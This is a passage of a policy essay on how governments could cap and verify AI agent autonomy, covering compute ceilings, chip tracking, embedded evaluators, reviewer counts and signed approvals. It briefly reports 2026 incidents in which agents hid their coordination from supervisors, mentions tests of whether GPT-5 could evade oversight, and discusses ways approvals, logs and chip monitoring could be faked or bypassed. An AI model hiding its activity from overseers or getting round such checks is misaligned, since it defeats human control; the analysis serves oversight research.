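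Running time is easy to log, but a cap on it is an increasingly weak limit on how much work agents do. A model that works twice as fast does twice as much under the same cap, and 100 agents that run for an hour each can do as much as one that runs for four days. A time limit might also affect little of what agents do now. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and in January 2026 only about one in 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes.

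A limit on agents per supervisor is meant to leave the supervisor enough time to oversee each one. Someone with 20 agents has an average of 24 minutes for each in an eight-hour day, which may be plenty for routine work. The agreement would have to specify whether an agent that starts 50 helpers counts as one agent or 51. An employer could also meet the limit by naming supervisors who never monitor their agents.

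Access to money and outside networks is easier for outsiders to check, because banks and network operators keep their own records, which the agent's owner cannot alter. Limiting this access is an indirect way to limit autonomy, so it would block harmless jobs, such as booking a train, and miss research that agents do entirely inside a company's network. It still looks like the best of the five units for agents that deal with the public, perhaps combined with a short list of actions that always need approval, but an agreement would need a different unit for AI research.

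### A ban on AI that builds better AI

American politicians are already trying to write such a rule. In early November 2026, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. When asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

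That bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it. It would forbid anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six traits, one of which is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. This is a limit on capability, so a prosecutor would need evidence of what the model can do, such as its results on research tasks. Records of human approval would make no difference, and a company could break the law by developing or possessing a model it never used.

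Sanders and Casar, who sponsored the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, said in September that current models can already automate research to build smarter AI. *Reason* therefore concludes that the bill would outlaw systems that leading companies have today. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, but it is unclear what the bill means by "greatly".

Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has planned a bill closer to an automation limit. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reported that the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their objectives, containment or shutdown controls on their own. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity.

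To enforce Khanna's ban, the agency would need a developer's internal records of who proposed each change to a model, wrote the code, started the training run and judged the result. The clearest breach would be a training run that an agent started from its own account, with no human approval in the log. But a company could easily have a researcher start a run that agents had designed entirely.

A limit on the share of research done without people would depend on how the agreement defines that share. Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments in a month. AI agents think of 900 of them, write the code for all 1,000, and start them after a researcher approves the whole list with one click. The share done without people is 90 percent if measured by ideas, 100 percent by code and zero by approvals.

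AI's share of the work can also rise without people doing any less. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, objects that this measure doesn't account for how AI changes what work a company does. If researchers still run their usual 100 experiments and agents add 900 that nobody would have bothered to run before, the AI share rises from zero to 90 percent.

Negotiators could try to limit how much AI speeds up research. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. But the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If a treaty set the limit at 2, the same company could be well under or far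 over it depending on the analysis, much as one seismic reading could support either view of whether a Soviet nuclear test exceeded the limit.

Some members of Congress want better records before anyone sets a limit. Reps. George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan have proposed letting federal evaluators ask developers to estimate how much work they complete without human review, and to explain their methods (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). Another bill would make companies preserve model weights and activity logs after certain incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. Those records would help investigators, but a laboratory could gradually automate its research without ever having a reportable incident.

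### Who can see inside a developer

Outside groups have mostly tested models. OpenAI has let independent groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4, and their tests of GPT-5 included how well it could work on long tasks and whether it could evade oversight. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

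In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

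METR staff had been studying Anthropic's research since August. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

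The public learned much less than METR did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it did so in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

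Inside access did reveal something that outsiders could not have found. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

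OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements for four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. If the scope leaves out how agents carry out research, an assessor may be unable to check an autonomy cap.

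Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises to slow AI development verifiable, and compared them to bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that a bank cannot dismiss its regulator, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also cites METR's small staff and its social ties to people at AI companies. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic in print is some evidence of independence, but Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's authority. Khanna's plan would address this by placing auditors in every leading laboratory who report directly to a federal agency, and by making it a crime for employees to disable logging.

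In incidents in 2026, developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and some agents tried to hide their coordination from their supervisors, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). An assessor who sees everything the company sees could therefore miss a breach.

### Whether rivals would accept such access

A Chinese inspector at Anthropic, or an American one at a Chinese laboratory, would be much harder to arrange. Anthropic withheld details from a public report because they might help competitors, and a foreign inspector who saw those details could take them home. Inspectors under the INF Treaty could measure neutrons through a closed canister without learning how to build a warhead. But someone checking how far a laboratory has automated its research has to look at how it does research, which is what a rival most wants to know. In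 Coe and Vaynman's terms, any inspection with enough access to be convincing would probably reveal too much to be safe.

Governments could instead have each country's own assessors carry out the inspections and then exchange conclusions. Beijing would have doubts about relying on an American nonprofit that works at a company's invitation. Washington would have similar doubts about Chinese assessors, particularly if they answered to the government that had signed the agreement.

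Such doubts would take away most of the value of a clean report. In the earlier example, an inspection able to catch half of all violators found nothing, which raised an observer's confidence from 70 to 82 percent. If the observer thinks the rival's government would suppress four of every five damaging reports, a clean report raises that confidence only to 72 percent.

A narrower agreement has a better chance of working. Both governments could require a named person to approve every training run above a certain size, and require laboratories to log who approved it and when, but nothing about the method. Six inspectors could each check 50 randomly chosen entries a day, or 300 in total. If 1 percent of the approvals were false, the inspectors would probably find at least one, provided they could recognize a false approval. They would not find a training run that the laboratory had left out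 of the log unless they also knew how many chips the laboratory had and what the chips were doing.

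## Using limits on chips and computing to cap AI autonomy

Inspectors looking for a training run that a laboratory left out of its log would have to start with the chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, and a large training run takes thousands of them, so inspectors could count them somewhat as arms inspectors once counted missiles. But much of an AI system's ability lies in its software, and the same 10,000 chips can run a weak model one year and a strong one the next. A limit on compute therefore only approximates a limit on capability or autonomy, and it can be inaccurate for both.

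Compute limits can restrict AI autonomy by limiting how capable agents become, if they cover training, or how many agents can work at once, if they cover running models. Neither kind of limit determines whether agents ask a person before acting.

### How closely compute tracks ability and risk

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that OpenAI's estimated research and training compute grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizons of its agents. In the paper's theoretical model, compute growth causes time horizon growth, so halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of time horizons. But OpenAI's staff also grew in those years, and the matching growth rates are not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

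Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which imply that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If a treaty kept the same compute ceiling for three years, a laboratory training at that ceiling could end up with a model that would have taken 23 to 64 times as much compute to train at the start of the treaty.

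Better data also reduces the compute needed for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7, for a combined factor of about 44, without any new chips. They warn that data quality may matter less for large models.

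A compute ceiling might also slow the search for better algorithms, because some improvements help mainly at large scale. One example is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the switch helped as much as a 6-fold increase in compute for tiny training runs and a 28-fold increase for runs 100 times as large. Laboratories limited to small runs would have gained much less from the switch.

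Another problem is that models also improve after pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict text. Developers track pretraining by a model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, the model practices tasks such as writing code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining loss, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures when developers began using more reinforcement learning and letting models reason for longer. A ceiling on pretraining compute alone would have missed these gains, but a ceiling on all compute would have restrained them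 somewhat, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning also use chips.

Progress in pretraining itself then sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from compute and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

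A user of the forum LessWrong offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026), in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and its unused compute all at once. If so, compute partly caused the jump. But the jump would also show that a company can advance quickly with chips it already has, which a limit on buying new ones would not prevent.

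OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on loss. Each developer would promise not to cross a given loss level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss reflects gains in efficiency that a compute limit misses. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), and a limit on loss could push laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning. Rivals would also find a loss limit harder to check than a compute limit, because they would need access to the model and loss scores from different model families are hard to compare.

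Some critics doubt that any single measure tracks risk. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that people should pay at least as much attention to how much development work AI does and how well developers monitor it. Fujimoto and Benz point out that AI advances can come from small laboratories and computing clusters, unlike nuclear weapons, which need extensive infrastructure. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use training compute as an example of something to limit, but call it only "sometimes a proxy for risk".

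The critics' case is especially strong for autonomy. A modest model with access to a bank account and no supervisor could do damage that a much larger model limited to a chat window could not. Compute is a better guide to the most capable models and the largest groups of agents, because both need many chips.

### Finding and counting the chips

Inspectors could start by visiting declared data centers, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. They could also track new chips from the factory until their owners destroy them, checking a random sample along the way. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if governments granted access. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Chips already in use are harder to track, since someone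 would have to locate them all first.

A newer method would locate chips by timing their replies to messages. A server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers of the server. Replies to several servers would narrow down the location. But anyone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place, and Scher and Thiergart think the method probably needs more secure chips.

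Inspectors can use a chip count to set an upper bound on how many agents a site could be running, which helps them check an owner's claims about supervision. The count doesn't show whether humans approve what those agents do.

### Checking what the chips did

Owners would next declare what they did with their chips, including the models they trained and the code and data they used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, proposes sending these declarations to a small computing cluster that both sides trust. The verifier would supply and guard the machines, while the owner would control what information left the cluster, perhaps only a yes or no on compliance. Engineers still have to build such clusters.

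The verifier would then re-run random samples of the declared work:

1. The owner declares a training run and hands over copies of the model saved at regular points.
2. The verifier picks a stretch between two of these points.
3. The trusted cluster starts from the first copy and repeats the training with the declared code and data.
4. If the result roughly matches the second copy, that stretch passes.

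A cheater might be able to fake a record that passes the tests without having done the declared training, and researchers do not yet know which further tests would rule this out.

The verifier also has to look for work the owner did not declare. In a 30-day month, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If declared work and idle time account for 6.9 million, the missing 300,000 are equivalent to about 417 chips running all month. Power sensors could provide a separate but imprecise estimate of how much the chips worked. With an error of 5 percent, the owner could hide the work of 500 chips.

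The verifier could re-run an agent's work in the same way, but this would not show that a human had approved it. Suppose an agent's log contains a request for approval to send a payment, the reply "approved" and then the payment. Re-running the model can confirm that it would send the payment after receiving that reply, but not whether a person or a script wrote the reply, because the model receives the same text in both cases.

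### Monitoring chips and their connections

Monitoring built into the chips would give the fullest view of what they run. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a certificate for each job, stating which model, code and data the job used. Some of today's chips have early versions of the necessary features, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, attackers could probably get around them. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually cannot fix hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

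Separate devices would avoid some of these problems. One such device, a network tap, copies a sample of the data passing between servers. A connection that carries 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small part of the data. No one yet knows how to work out from these samples exactly what program the servers ran. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a secure processor attached to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined need years of research.

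Scher and Thiergart also suggest limiting the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which could send out text but would be too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. The method looks practical for limiting training. It would do little to limit autonomy, because agents mostly send and receive text, and the 128 chips could run them all day without supervision.

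Chip certificates and network taps could provide some evidence about approval. If an agent sent a payment order before any approval message arrived, a complete record would expose the breach. If the approval message came first, the record would show the right order of events but not whether a person had sent the approval.

### What employees could reveal

Whistleblower programs, interviews and spying need little new technology. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees privately read some of their employer's claims and meet verifiers regularly in person. An employee who was told to approve everything without looking could tell the verifiers about that instruction, which no sensor could detect.

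Whistleblowing is more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 94 percent. If only ten trusted people knew, it would be about 10 percent. A laboratory that automates its research needs fewer researchers, so the violation would leave fewer potential witnesses. Some people would still have to build and maintain the data centers, but they might not know what the agents were doing.

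### Counting the reviewers

Inspectors could also check whether a site has enough people to supervise its agents. The number of people who must be reviewing at any moment is

reviewers = agents × actions per minute × minutes per review

If a site runs 100,000 agents that each propose one action a minute, and each action takes 30 seconds to review, the site needs 100,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 50,000 reviewers working at once. To cover every hour of the week, the company would need about 210,000 people working 40 hours each. At $20 an hour, their wages would be roughly $8.8 billion a year. A workforce of that size would be easy to find in the company's accounts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes financial audits among its supplementary checks.

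Suppose the auditors find only 2,000 reviewers on duty. The reviewers could spend an average of 1.2 seconds on each action, or review 4 percent of the actions for 30 seconds each. The owner's claim that a person genuinely reviews every action is then false, and the auditors can establish this without reading any approval records.

Finding all 50,000 people would prove much less, because they might approve every request without reading it, or another AI system might tell them what to click. The calculation shows only whether careful review was possible.

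The result also depends on figures that the owner can dispute. The chips might run 100,000 agents based on a small model, but only 20,000 based on a model that needs five times as much compute. An owner with 10,000 reviewers would have enough for 20,000 agents, so it would have a reason to claim that it was using the larger model. The verifier would have to re-run samples to check the claim.

A narrower rule makes the check much weaker. If only one action in 1,000 needs approval, because the rest are harmless steps such as opening a file, the site needs only 50 reviewers. Nearly any company could hire 50 people, whether or not they actually reviewed the actions.

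The people who review the agents' actions may not work for the site's owner. A cloud company that runs 100,000 agents for 100,000 customers could truthfully say that each customer approves their own agent's actions, and those customers would not be on its payroll. Comparing the number of employees with the number of agents therefore works best for an organization that runs agents for itself, such as a laboratory that has automated its research. If the laboratory has 3,000 employees and 100,000 busy agents, people cannot be reviewing each step.

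### Three designs for a cap

Negotiators could use these methods to enforce at least three kinds of limit. The first is a cap on compute, such as the number of chips a country may have or use for AI. The second is a cap on how many agents may run at once at declared sites. The third is a rule that certain actions need a person's signature, and monitored hardware blocks those actions without it.

| | Ceiling on compute | Ceiling on running agents | Signed approvals |
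|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Good for large sites | Moderate, because agents can look like other uses | Good for signatures, poor for whether anyone thought before signing |
| Breakout time | Probably months to gather many more chips, but minutes to stop asking for approval | Minutes or hours to switch servers from other work | Long if the hardware is secure, minutes if agents can run elsewhere |
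| Lost benefits | Large, since it also restricts supervised uses | Moderate | Small, apart from delays |
| Secrets at risk | Few | Records of how customers and staff use models | The most, including what agents do and who approves it |

The compute ceiling is the only one of the three that could soon come close to meeting Nitze's standard. If a state needed eight months to secretly gather enough extra chips, and inspectors noticed after three, other states would have five months to respond. But inspectors would detect only violations of the chip limit. A state under the ceiling could let all its AI agents act without approval, and its chip count would not change.

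The ceiling would also become less effective as algorithms improved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says it is unrealistic to prevent violations indefinitely with a fixed amount of compute. It describes verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defenses before those capabilities spread. Governments could also gain time by restricting chip production, at a higher economic cost.

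A ceiling on the number of agents running at once is closer to what a cap is meant to limit, and negotiators could base it on the number of reviewers. With 500 reviewers on duty, a laboratory could run up to 1,000 agents if each agent proposed one action a minute and each review took 30 seconds. It could run more if it hired more reviewers or had its agents propose fewer actions. This ceiling would be hard to verify because servers could switch from answering customers' questions to running agents within five minutes. Verifiers would need continuous monitoring that could distinguish agents from ordinary chats, which power readings alone probably could not do.

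Signed approvals come closest to a human-authorization rule. They would work like the coded firing commands proposed for drones. A reviewer would sign each action with a physical key, and a monitored server would release only signed actions and keep a hash for auditors. A script could not approve payments without access to a key, but a person could still sign without reading the request.

The hardware would also have to cover more than the AI chips. A chip that runs a model produces text, and an ordinary computer then turns that text into a payment or a command. If the owner could copy the text to an unmonitored computer, the action would need no signature. The check is safest at the receiving end, such as at a bank that refuses unsigned payments from registered agents, but research inside a laboratory has no outside recipient to check for signatures.

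Governments may also fear giving a rival a way to switch off their chips. Under one proposal in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, chips would need new licenses regularly to keep working, but the owner would issue the licenses and the verifier could only watch. The verifier could discover undeclared chips but not disable them.

Between the United States and China, a compute ceiling backed by inspections and whistleblowers is the most practical of the three limits, even though it provides the least information about human control. Signed approvals make more sense within one country, where a regulator can demand access and banks can refuse unsigned payments. A ceiling on agents would be most useful for large laboratories, because inspectors can compare the number of agents with the number of staff.

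All three would probably miss a downloaded model running on a few dozen chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers only the use of thousands of chips over several months, partly because checking smaller operations would mean intruding on much less powerful computers, perhaps even personal ones. As algorithms improve, a few dozen chips will be able to run more and better agents.
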